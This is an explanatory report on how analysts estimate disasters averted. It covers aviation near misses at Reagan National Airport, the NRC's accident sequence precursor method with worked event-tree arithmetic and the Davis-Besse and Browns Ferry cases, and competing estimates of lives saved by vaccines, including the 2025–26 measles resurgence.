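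The NTSB found a similar drift at Reagan, where visual separation had worked for years. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a controller's traffic warning before he had found the plane, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB calls this "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept departures from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet.

But the experiments measured individual choices in hypothetical situations, so they do not show why FAA managers left Route 4 in place. The controllers who responded to the 2013 event clearly treated it as a disaster that almost happened. Their managers had other reasons to resist change, including security and the pressure to keep traffic moving. In 2023 the regional approach control centre asked to reduce arrivals at Reagan, and according to the tower's operations manager, district management called the request "too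 political".

### Changes after the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters over that part of the river immediately after the accident. In February 2025 it temporarily stopped using visual separation between helicopters and planes at Reagan, according to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. On 11 March, the NTSB asked the FAA to close the dangerous section of Route 4 whenever planes were using runway 33. Three days later, the FAA removed that section from its charts altogether. It also cut the maximum arrival rate on the main runway in good weather from 36 planes an hour to 30.

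Close calls continued after the collision, although they did not all involve the same danger. On 1 May 2025 an army helicopter heading for the Pentagon came within 0.4 miles and 200 feet of an airliner, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. That would have met the loosest of the three definitions in the NTSB's counts. The NTSB also investigated a later encounter in which the presidential helicopter, Marine One, and an airliner were about 0.82 nautical miles and 700 feet apart, too far to meet any of the definitions. Investigators now seem to examine encounters that would have drawn little attention before the collision, so reports from before and after it are hard to compare.

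In its final report, the NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Outsiders could then compare airports and check the FAA's conclusions. But the NTSB cannot force the FAA to adopt its recommendations, and a public database would not oblige anyone to act on it. Controllers had already identified where the danger was, but no manager was required to either move the route or explain in writing why it should stay.

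## Nuclear power: calculating how close each event came to an accident

Investigators counted 85 very close passes at Reagan, but the count does not show how likely each was to end in a collision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has tried to calculate this likelihood for nuclear accidents since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each serious event at a reactor was to end in core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The NRC calls this estimate the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance of core damage given what had already failed.

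*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the head of the NRC's research office, traces the programme to a committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. That 1975 study estimated the risk from nuclear power by working out how accidents might unfold and how often. In September 1978, six months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the committee recommended applying the same analysis to actual events.

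### Thresholds and recent results

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the programme covers two kinds of event. For events that disrupted the plant, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability. For broken equipment that didn't disrupt the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The source also links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began.

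| Category | Minimum probability |
|---|---|
| Precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 |

Disruptions sometimes have to meet a higher threshold, because they count as precursors only if they were at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling. That danger varies between plants. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a 6 in a million probability of leading to an accident, but it did not count because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. In July, a loss of grid power at South Texas did count, with a probability of 4 in a million. The count of precursors therefore excludes some events that were more dangerous than others it includes.

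The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC analysts dismissed 141 at the first screening, examined the other 24, and ended the year with ten precursors. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk.

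Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight and the owners' risk management are effective, but the figures only weakly support that. When two events account for most of a decade's risk, one more or one fewer such event would change the total greatly, and a real trend would be hard to detect. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators reached 16 in the last three years, equalling the record, but even that increase was not statistically significant.

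### A worked example

Suppose a storm cuts a reactor off from the grid while one of its two emergency diesel generators is down for maintenance. The other generator starts, and the plant shuts down safely. The fuel still produces heat after shutdown, so the plant needs power or some other means to keep water flowing over the fuel.

To calculate how close this came to core damage, an analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a piece of equipment or an operator could succeed or fail. Anything that failed in the real event gets a failure probability of 1. Anything that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failing, because it might not have worked on another day. The numbers here are invented:

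- The remaining generator fails with a probability of 0.05.
- If it does, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can supply water until the batteries that control it run down. The pump fails with a probability of 0.1.
- Operators fail to restore power in time with a probability of 0.5 if the steam pump has failed, or 0.1 if it is working and gives them several more hours.
- If the generator works, all the cooling pumps still fail with a probability of 0.001, and operators then fail to cool the core another way with a probability of 0.1.

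| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Generator fails, steam pump fails, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Generator fails, steam pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| Generator works, all pumps fail, operators find no other way | 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0071 |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path because every event on it has to happen, then adds the results because only one path can happen at a time. The total is about 7 in 1,000, which would make this a significant precursor. A similar event happened in 1996, when the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost grid power while one of its generators was unavailable. NRC (2004) lists it among 18 significant precursors since 1979.

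If both generators had been available, both would have had to fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 if the failures are independent. The total would then drop to about 0.00045. But two generators of the same design may share a fault. If the first was out of service because of a bad part that the second might also contain, an analyst might raise the second's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.2. The total would then be 0.028, four times the original estimate, even though the plant had behaved the same way.

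The same tree can be used to assess a fault that occurs without a disruption. Suppose the generator was broken for 90 days while the grid stayed up, and the plant loses grid power once every 25 years on average. The chance of losing grid power during those 90 days was about 1%. The fault would have raised the probability of core damage after such a loss from 0.00045 to 0.0071, so it added about 7 in 100,000 to the overall probability of core damage.

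### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. Corrosion had gone through 6.63 inches of carbon steel, and only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not meant to hold back the pressure, was still doing so. The workers found the cavity by chance, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy note on the lessons of the case. The crack that caused it had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

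The owner found two more problems later that year. If the liner had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and pumps would eventually have had to return it from a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates that the three problems together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. Analysts started with expert judgements of how large the cavity had been a year earlier, then simulated many ways it could have grown. They put the chance of a large break that year at 3%, a medium one at 1.5% and a small one at 17%.

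Most of the risk came from a large break followed by a blocked sump. The analysts estimated a 20% chance that debris would reduce the flow below what the pumps needed, and an 80% chance that the pumps would then fail. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.0048, or four-fifths of the total.

The NRC had rated the three problems separately in its inspection process, and those ratings implied much less danger than the combined estimate. A blocked sump hardly matters until the reactor starts losing water, and the corroded lid made that far more likely. Near-miss systems that file each fault as a separate report can miss this kind of combination.

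The exact figure is uncertain. In the preliminary analysis, it ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, depending on the assumptions about the sump. Every value in that range is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification is more reliable than the figure.

The estimate also depends on which facts the analysts held fixed. Workers had measured the cavity and knew that the liner had held, but the analysts treated the condition of the lid as uncertain because the corrosion could have progressed differently without anyone noticing. That is reasonable for judging how dangerous it was to run the plant this way, but it doesn't show how close the actual liner was to bursting.

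The 6 in 1,000 figure is the probability of core damage, not of harm to the public. The NRC noted that the concrete containment building and other systems could still have protected people if the core had been damaged. An estimate of averted harm would also need the chance of a radioactive release and the number of people it would have affected.

### The dispute over the first accident rate

The programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), used the scores of individual events to estimate how often accidents happen. Minarick and Kukielka searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more of leading to severe core damage. Combining the scores gave a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years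 (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), compared with an average of about 0.3 in risk studies of individual plants.

Three events dominated the result. Three Mile Island had a probability of 1 because it damaged the core. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which burned the cables controlling much of the plant's safety equipment, had a probability of 0.39. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California had one of 0.25.

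The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the report and concluded that the rate was 30 times too high. It objected that the event trees did not match the equipment at real plants, that some of the events were irrelevant, and that the report gave operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue adds that the institute counted reactor operating time into 1982 but no precursors after 1979, and assumed that repairs after Three Mile Island and other accidents would work.

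The two rates describe partly different things, because Minarick and Kukielka estimated the danger in the 1970s, while the institute allowed for later improvements. US reactors ran for 432 reactor-years in the period the report covered. At the report's rate, one would expect 0.7 to 1.9 cases of severe core damage in that time, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 at a rate 30 times lower. The one case that occurred, Three Mile Island, favours the higher rate for the 1970s, but less strongly than it seems, because that accident accounted for about half of the report's estimate.

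The report's preface had warned that the rate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. The institute's correction was within that range.

### Two scores for one fire

The Browns Ferry fire shows that analysts can estimate very different probabilities from the same facts. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compared the two assessments. The reviewers worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka, so the review was less independent than its title suggests.

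For the core to be damaged, the high-pressure water supply had to fail. Even then, operators could save it by lowering the reactor's pressure and using weaker pumps, so at least one of those steps had to fail too.

| Failure | Minarick and Kukielka | Industry institute |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
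| Resulting probability of core damage | 0.39 | under 0.0036 |

These three disagreements explain nearly all of the hundredfold gap. The first set of numbers gives 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33, and failures of long-term cooling add most of the rest. The second set gives 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035.

A score of 1.0 for the high-pressure supply was too pessimistic. Basin and colleagues point out that one small pump kept running throughout the fire. It supplied less than half the water needed, but operators could have roughly doubled the flow by opening a valve on a test line, which they didn't do. The institute's 0.05 depends on operators finding such solutions during a fire, and at Three Mile Island the operators' own mistakes helped cause the damage. The true probability was probably between the two scores, but it can't be determined more precisely from the records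 of the fire.

The estimated danger of an event is too high if the analysis leaves out a way to save the reactor, and too low if it leaves out a way the reactor could fail. The reporting rules of the 1970s did not cover some failures in supporting systems, such as compressed air and ventilation, even though one such failure could disable several safety systems at once. The analysts also had no reports of accident sequences that had never begun. But precursors can expose gaps in other models. A 1979 loss of cooling water at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, for example, was missing from the plant's own unpublished risk study.

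Failure rates were another weak point. Minarick and Kukielka estimated from just eight events that a plant's backup feedwater system would fail 1.1 times per 1,000 demands. The institute's figure was about 0.2 and the Reactor Safety Study's about 0.04. An NRC comparison found that the reliability of these systems differed by up to a hundredfold between plants, so any average could be badly wrong for a particular plant. By the time of the Davis-Besse analysis, the NRC was using a model of the specific plant.

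### Adding up near misses

Adding scores from different events is riskier than adding the paths in one event tree, because the same possible accident can be counted twice. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there are 40 losses of grid power, and that each plant has one backup generator, which is broken 5% of the time. On average, two of the losses would coincide with a broken generator. An analyst can calculate this from the power losses, by multiplying 40 by 5%, or from the generator failures, by multiplying the 50 reactor-years with a broken generator by 0.04 power losses a year. Adding the two results gives four, twice the correct number.

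Minarick and Kukielka limited this problem by adding up only events that had disrupted a plant and roughly correcting for double counting. The NRC's current annual index combines precursors that disrupted a plant with those that did not, so it is more useful for tracking changes over time than as an accident rate.

The institute also objected to adding a real accident, counted with a probability of 1, to events that had ended safely. Basin and colleagues defend this as an established statistical method. The simplest alternative, dividing one accident by 432 reactor-years, gives 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years but ignores every near miss. But Basin and colleagues also say the combined rate should be used only as an indicator of past performance, because plants change their equipment and procedures after serious events.

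Minogue reached a similar conclusion. The memo calls the overall accident rate the least reliable of the programme's results, because it is furthest from anything people observed. The most reliable use of the results is to rank the events, because an error that affects every score in the same way changes the rate but not the order. A regulator can use the order to decide what to investigate first. Still, the institute disputed part of the ranking, moving the Rancho Seco failure from third place to sixteenth but keeping the Browns Ferry fire in second.

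### Asking how a past event could have been worse

The NRC's method needs a detailed model of the plant. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk specialist, developed a looser approach for hazards that lack such a model, and the insurance market Lloyd's published a report on it in 2017, *Reimagining history*. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo (2021) argues that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although events could have turned out differently. He says analysts should look for small changes that could have turned a past event into a disaster. An alternative that is worse than what happened is called a downward counterfactual.

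At Davis-Besse, the NRC's estimate of 6 in 1,000 covers the risk in the year before workers found the cavity. A downward counterfactual could instead start on the day of the discovery, which happened by chance. If the workers had finished their repairs without noticing the cavity, the owner might have restarted the reactor, allowing the corrosion to continue. The NRC's estimate does not include that risk.

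The approach also encourages people to see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, the interpretation that led to more caution in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues. Its weakness is that almost any event could have been worse in some way. Without a probability for each change, an analyst can show that a disaster was possible but not that it was likely. Searching only for worse outcomes will also make the past seem more dangerous than it was.

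### What the calculation requires

The accuracy of a conditional probability depends on the model of how accidents unfold. Engineers can test parts of the model. For example, laboratory trials confirmed that debris would quickly wreck the Davis-Besse pumps. Engineers can also check whether real events follow sequences that the model includes.

The calculation also needs failure rates for pumps, valves, generators and operators. Nuclear plants test their safety equipment routinely and have reported failures for decades. AI developers have no comparable record, though they can re-run an AI system from the same starting point and count how often it causes harm.

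Finally, someone with access to the plant has to find the faults. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, and one of them, a generator failure at Waterford, had no event report. But the NRC (2026) gave itself a red rating on completing its basic inspections in 2025. Inspectors also have to recognize the significance of what they see. An NRC inspector at Davis-Besse saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid in 2000, two years before the workers found the hole.

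## Vaccination: estimates of lives saved

Epidemiologists can try to estimate how many deaths vaccination has averted because they have long records of what measles, tetanus and polio did before vaccines. The largest estimate covers the fifty years since the World Health Organization (WHO) launched the Expanded Programme on Immunization in 1974 to bring vaccines to every country. In *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases had averted 154 million deaths over that period. About 146 million of these deaths would have been among children under five, and measles vaccine accounted for 93.7 million of the total.

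### A calculation for one country

The simplest estimate for a single vaccine multiplies five numbers:

**deaths averted = births × infection risk × fatality × coverage × efficacy**

Infection risk is the share of children who would catch the disease without a vaccine, and fatality is the share of infected children who die. Coverage is the share of children who receive the vaccine, and efficacy is the share of those children whom it protects.

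Suppose a country has 1 million births a year. Without a vaccine, 90% of the children would catch measles and 2% of those would die, so the baseline is 18,000 deaths. If 80% of children receive a vaccine that works in 95% of them, the vaccine protects 76% of all children and averts 13,680 deaths.

The other 240,000 children also benefit, because the virus has fewer people to spread through. If their risk of infection falls from 90% to 50%, 2,400 of them die instead of 4,320. Tetanus vaccine has no such indirect effect, since people do not catch tetanus from one another.

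Suppose better nutrition and hospital care cut the fatality rate from 2% to 0.5%. The vaccine would then prevent as many infections as before, but a quarter as many deaths.

| What the analyst includes | Deaths without vaccine | Deaths with vaccine | Deaths averted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct protection only | 18,000 | 4,320 | 13,680 |
| Direct and indirect protection | 18,000 | 2,400 | 15,600 |
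| The same, with better medical care | 4,500 | 600 | 3,900 |

Deaths in this country have fallen from 18,000 to 600, and the share attributed to the vaccine depends on whether the analyst counts the vaccine or better care first. The vaccine accounts for 15,600 of the 17,400 deaths prevented (90%) if it is counted first, and 3,900 (22%) if better care is counted first. Shattock and colleagues allowed for the actual improvements in care, which gives vaccines the smaller share. On that basis, they attribute 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccination, with regional figures from 21% in the Western Pacific to 52% in Africa.

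The measles fatality rate also varies widely between places. The Pan American Health Organization's *Public Health Risk Assessment Related to Measles* (2026) gives a rate of up to 10% in badly malnourished populations with poor health care. Across the Americas in the first half of 2026, 46 of 45,262 people with confirmed measles died, or about 0.1%. Counting indirect protection, the vaccine in the example would avert 78,000 deaths a year at a 10% fatality rate and 780 at 0.1%.

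### How the estimate reached 154 million

Shattock and colleagues could not use one method for every disease, because the available models and data differed.

| Disease | Deaths averted (millions) | Main method |
|---|---:|---|
| Measles | 93.7 | Simulated spread in 194 countries |
| Tetanus | 27.9 | Worked back from estimated deaths |
| Whooping cough | 13.2 | Worked back from estimated deaths |
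| Tuberculosis | 10.9 | Worked back from estimated deaths |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type b | 2.8 | Extended earlier simulations |
| Polio | 1.6 | Simulated spread in 194 countries |
| Eight others | 3.8 | Mostly extended earlier simulations |

For measles and polio, Shattock and colleagues simulated the spread of the virus in every WHO member state over all 50 years, with and without vaccination. For diseases such as hepatitis B and rotavirus, they used earlier simulations, which covered at most 110 countries and no years before 2000. They filled in the missing countries using regressions on social and economic data, and the missing years using fitted curves that relate the number of people vaccinated to the number of deaths averted. Some of these curves flatten as coverage rises, because each extra dose prevents fewer deaths once the disease has become rare.

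Using regression to fill in whole countries has little effect on the total, because the diseases concerned account for at most 6.6 million of the averted deaths, or about 4%.

Working back from estimated deaths matters much more, since it produced about a third of the total. In simplified form, if 1,000 people died of tetanus in a country where vaccination protected 80% of those at risk, 5,000 would have died without it, so the vaccine averted 4,000 deaths. If vaccination really protected 90%, the same calculation gives 9,000 deaths averted. A modest error in coverage can therefore more than double the result. Shattock and colleagues took the coverage figures as given. Where they had none for 1974–79, they assumed that coverage in poorer countries rose in a straight line from zero in 1974 to the known figure for 1980, and that coverage in rich countries was at the 1980 figure throughout.

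The baseline is a world in which nobody received any of these vaccines after 1974. The estimate therefore measures the effect of the vaccines, which is larger than the effect of WHO's programme because some countries already vaccinated children and would have continued without it. Shattock and colleagues nevertheless credit the programme with the largest contribution to infant survival over the period. The difference between the two effects may be modest, since fewer than 5% of the world's children were receiving three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine in 1974. But nobody knows how many countries would have started vaccinating without WHO.

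### Omissions and uncertainty

Shattock and colleagues call their figure a conservative minimum because it omits some of the lives that vaccines save. They excluded vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Their baseline assumed that smallpox had already disappeared, so the total does not include lives saved by its eradication. It also leaves out deaths that today's hepatitis B vaccinations will prevent decades from now.

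Because of these omissions, all vaccines together probably averted more deaths than the 14 programmes did. The figure of 154 million for those programmes could still be too high, since the estimates for measles or tetanus could be too high. Shattock and colleagues also left out possible effects of vaccines on other diseases, which they acknowledge could lower the benefit of some vaccines and raise that of others.

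The study gives no final margin of error because many of the underlying models did not supply enough information to carry their uncertainty through to the total. Its statistical methods produced ranges, but Shattock and colleagues warn that the widths were arbitrary and that readers should not treat the ranges as bounds on the result.

Two earlier estimates suggest how much the choice of method can change such a figure. Li, Mukandavire and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, estimated that vaccination averted 37 million deaths (range 30 to 48 million) in 98 countries between 2000 and 2019. Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues (2021), in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, estimated 50 million (range 41 to 62 million) for the same diseases and years. They included 14 more countries and assigned each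 prevented death to the year of the vaccination, so a hepatitis B vaccination in 2010 counts toward their total even if the death it prevents would have come in 2050.

Outsiders can check more of this work than of the Year 2000 repairs, because Shattock and colleagues published their data and code. But WHO paid for the study and employs six of its 21 authors. A WHO committee reviewed the methods in early 2024, and its *Report from the World Health Organization’s immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* records that the analysis would support advocacy for the programme's anniversary. This gives independent modellers a reason to re-run the code with other assumptions, though it is not evidence of an error.

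### Two estimates for COVID-19 vaccines

Estimates for COVID-19 vaccines differ far more. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination had averted 14.4 million deaths by December 2021. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimated that it averted about 2.5 million over nearly four years.

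| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | December 2020 to October 2024 |
| Area | 185 countries and territories, without China | World |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million | 2.5 million |
| Stated range | 13.7–15.9 million | 1.4–4.0 million |
| Deaths averted before the Omicron variant | 14.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Indirect protection | Included | Not included |

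The two estimates cover different periods, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Watson's period ended at the end of 2021, just as Omicron, a milder but more contagious variant, began to spread around the world. Compared over roughly the same months, the estimates differ by a factor of 13.

Watson and colleagues used a transmission model to infer from each country's reported COVID-19 deaths how readily the virus was spreading over time, given the vaccines in use. They then reran the model without vaccines, keeping the same underlying trend in transmission, and estimated lives saved as the difference in deaths between the two runs. When they used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, the estimate rose to 19.8 million.

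Ioannidis and colleagues used a multiplication much like the one for measles above, separately for each age group. Their 2024 preprint gives the inputs. About 469 million people aged 70 or over lived outside care homes. The preprint assumes that 46% of them received a vaccine before any infection, that 20% of those would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021, that 1.8% of the infections would have been fatal, and that vaccination prevented 75% of the deaths:

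**469 million × 0.46 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 ≈ 582,000 deaths averted**

The preprint's own table has 544,000, about 7% less than these inputs produce, but that is trivial beside the other uncertainties.

The assumption about infections explains much of the gap. Many governments lifted restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated, and the virus then spread more easily. Watson and colleagues removed vaccines from their model but kept the easier spread, and they state that they did not try to predict how governments and the public would have behaved without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only one in five vaccinated people would have caught the virus before Omicron, but they acknowledge that this figure is very uncertain.

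That assumption cannot explain the whole gap. If every vaccinated person would otherwise have caught the virus, the 1.1 million would rise to about 5.5 million. Also using the preprint's highest fatality rates raises the estimate to 8.4 million, and adding its highest figure for effectiveness raises it to 9.5 million. Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of their 19.8 million to direct protection. If the same share applies to the 14.4 million, the comparable number is still higher, at about 11.4 million. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from higher death rates in Watson's model, where infections are more deadly when hospitals are overwhelmed. Ioannidis and colleagues also point to high assumed fatality among the elderly and to measures of effectiveness made before protection had time to wane.

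Regional studies suggest that the lower estimate is too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite estimates that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023 and averted 1.18 million deaths in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these exceed the 2.5 million estimated for the whole world, even though they leave out the United States, India and China. But the European figure is far below Watson's estimate of 4.3 million in a single year for WHO's larger European region. The number of deaths that vaccines averted, compared with a world where governments kept more restrictions in place, probably lies between the two global estimates.

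Neither stated range reflects this disagreement. Watson's is narrow because it covers uncertainty about quantities inside the model but not about the choice of baseline. Ioannidis and colleagues got their range by changing one assumption at a time, and it widens to 1 to 6 million when they change two.

### The case against the models

In *Did Covid vaccines really save 12 million lives?*, Heneghan and Jefferson compared Watson's results with national death records. Watson's estimate for Britain, based on excess deaths, was 507,200 deaths averted. Britain recorded 667,479 deaths from all causes in 2021, so the estimate implies about 1.17 million deaths without vaccines. In 2020, with almost no vaccination, there were 689,629. The same calculation for Italy implies about 450,000 more deaths without vaccines than in 2020. Heneghan and Jefferson consider such numbers implausible and argue that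 only large randomised trials can show what a vaccine does.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt that Britain would have had 1.17 million deaths. As deaths rose, the government would almost certainly have kept or restored restrictions, and people would have stayed at home. But the comparison doesn't show that the model is wrong about the scenario it describes. Britain spent months of 2020 in lockdown and most people escaped infection, so that year is a poor guide to an unvaccinated country that reopened during the more contagious Delta wave. Watson and colleagues' estimates were also similar to others for countries with good death records. However, journalists who wrote that vaccines "saved 20 million lives" rarely mentioned that the figure assumes no change in behaviour.

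A deeper objection to both estimates, made in UnHerd (2025), is that the modellers assume vaccines save lives and then calculate how many. Because effectiveness is an input, the answer was certain to be positive. The modellers' best reply is that the input comes from trials and studies of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and that anyone can replace it with a lower figure. When Ioannidis and colleagues cut effectiveness to 40% before Omicron and 30% afterwards, they still estimated that vaccines averted 1.4 million deaths. According to The Washington Times (2025), Ioannidis said the results also refuted exaggerated claims by vaccine sceptics.

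### Tests outside the models

Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence on efficacy, because participants are assigned to groups at random and the groups should otherwise be alike. But efficacy is only one of the five numbers in the calculation. A trial can't show how many people in a country would have caught the disease without vaccination, and most vaccine trials are too small to measure deaths.

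Introducing a vaccine in stages can test a programme's effect on a larger scale. When a government can't supply every district at once, it can choose the order at random and compare districts that have the vaccine with those still waiting. The Gambia did this with hepatitis B vaccine from 1986, adding areas over about four years, so that researchers could later see whether vaccinated children developed less liver cancer. AI developers could test a new filter the same way, by switching it on first for randomly chosen accounts. That would work for common harms such as fraud, but a rare catastrophe would probably not occur in either group.

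Falling coverage provides another test. If vaccination was holding measles back, the disease should return, mainly among unvaccinated people. Measles suits this test because it spreads so easily. PAHO cites outbreaks in populations where only 3–7% of people were susceptible, and advises countries to keep coverage at 95% or more.

### The return of measles in 2025 and 2026

Measles cases in the Americas rose about thirtyfold in 2025, then tripled in the first half of 2026. The table combines PAHO's assessment, two of its earlier alerts (PAHO 2025, 2026), and more recent US figures.

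| Confirmed cases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All the Americas | 464 | 15,152 | 45,262 by mid-July |
| United States | 284 | 2,289 | 5,412 by mid-November |
| Canada | 146 | 5,436 | 1,102 by mid-July |
| Mexico | 7 | 6,428 | 12,120 by mid-July |
| Guatemala | 0 | 1 | 28,543 by mid-July |

A country loses its measles elimination status when the same strain circulates there for at least 12 months. An independent commission assesses this using laboratory and epidemiological evidence that each country submits, according to PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico*. PAHO announced that Canada lost its status in November 2025. The United States, which had eliminated measles in 2000, and Mexico both lost theirs on 17 November 2026. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026) reports that the virus was spreading largely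 among unvaccinated people, at the highest rate in more than 30 years.

That pattern is strong evidence that the vaccine works, because most people are vaccinated. About 92% of American kindergartners are, so if the vaccine did nothing, about 92% of cases among kindergartners should be in vaccinated children.

The link between national coverage and the number of cases is weaker. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) gives kindergarten coverage of 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year and 92.4% in 2025–26. Two doses protect about 97% of children, so the share of kindergarteners without protection rose from roughly 7.7% to 10.4%, or by about a third. Cases rose 19-fold between 2024 and 2026, partly because unvaccinated children tend to live near one another, so a national average doesn't show the places where the virus can spread freely. Case numbers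 also depend on whether the virus reaches those places. Guatemala went from one case to more than 28,000 without a comparable single-year collapse in vaccination. PAHO attributes the rise to gaps in immunity that had built up since the COVID-19 pandemic, along with travel, vaccine hesitancy and poor access to health care.

The outbreaks therefore support the infection part of the estimate by Shattock and colleagues much better than they support its number of deaths averted. US states reported ten deaths among the 5,412 cases in 2026, or about one in 540. Most of the estimated 93.7 million deaths averted by measles vaccine are based on much higher fatality rates in poorer countries, often decades ago, which an American outbreak can't test.

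Even the number of observed deaths is in dispute. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed six measles deaths when the states had reported ten. Contagion Live reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the CDC's director not to count the state-reported deaths, citing a lack of evidence that measles was responsible. Pennsylvania, which reported seven of them, counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless an unrelated event caused the death. The CDC is working with state epidemiologists on a standard definition.

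### Whether the numbers persuade anyone

Vaccination is especially prone to the preparedness paradox. As Shattock and colleagues note, the measurable benefit to each vaccinated person shrinks as the disease disappears. Parents may then weigh a rare side effect against an illness they have never seen, much as voters gave no credit for flood defences. An estimate such as 154 million lives saved is meant to show people the deaths that vaccination prevented, but experiments on vaccine messages give little reason to expect such information alone to have much effect.

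In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control group or to one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. One message explained that there was no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The others described the dangers of the diseases, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles. None made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The autism message reduced belief that the vaccine causes autism, but among the parents most hostile to vaccines, the share who said they would probably vaccinate fell from 70% to 45%. That drop is less certain because it comes from a small subgroup. The lack of any overall benefit is more secure, although the parents reported only their intentions.

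Other studies measured whether messages increased vaccination. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) found that 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. They told a random part of a sample of 2,101 people the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. Vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher among those who were told. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 19 kinds of text message on 47,306 American patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. The messages raised flu vaccination by about 5% on average, relative to patients who received none. The most effective message told patients that a dose was reserved for them.

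None of the three experiments tested an estimate of total lives saved. The closest thing they tested was a description of what the diseases can do, which had no detectable benefit. A direct test would show some parents the 154 million figure and others a figure for their own town, then check vaccination records a year later.

The estimates by Watson, Shattock and Ioannidis received wide attention, yet kindergarten vaccination coverage in the United States in 2025–26 was well below its level before the pandemic. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports that Kennedy had also unilaterally cut the number of vaccines recommended for children, over the objections of the American Academy of Pediatrics. His department continued to recommend the MMR vaccine, and the CDC said it had put $100 million into state and local health departments to reach communities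 where measles was spreading. The decline in coverage is discouraging, but it does not prove that the published estimates had no effect, because coverage might have fallen further without them.

The outbreaks themselves may have been more persuasive. ABC News also reported that health officials were seeing more interest in vaccination as measles spread. If that interest lasts only as long as the outbreaks, coverage could fall again once vaccination has controlled them.

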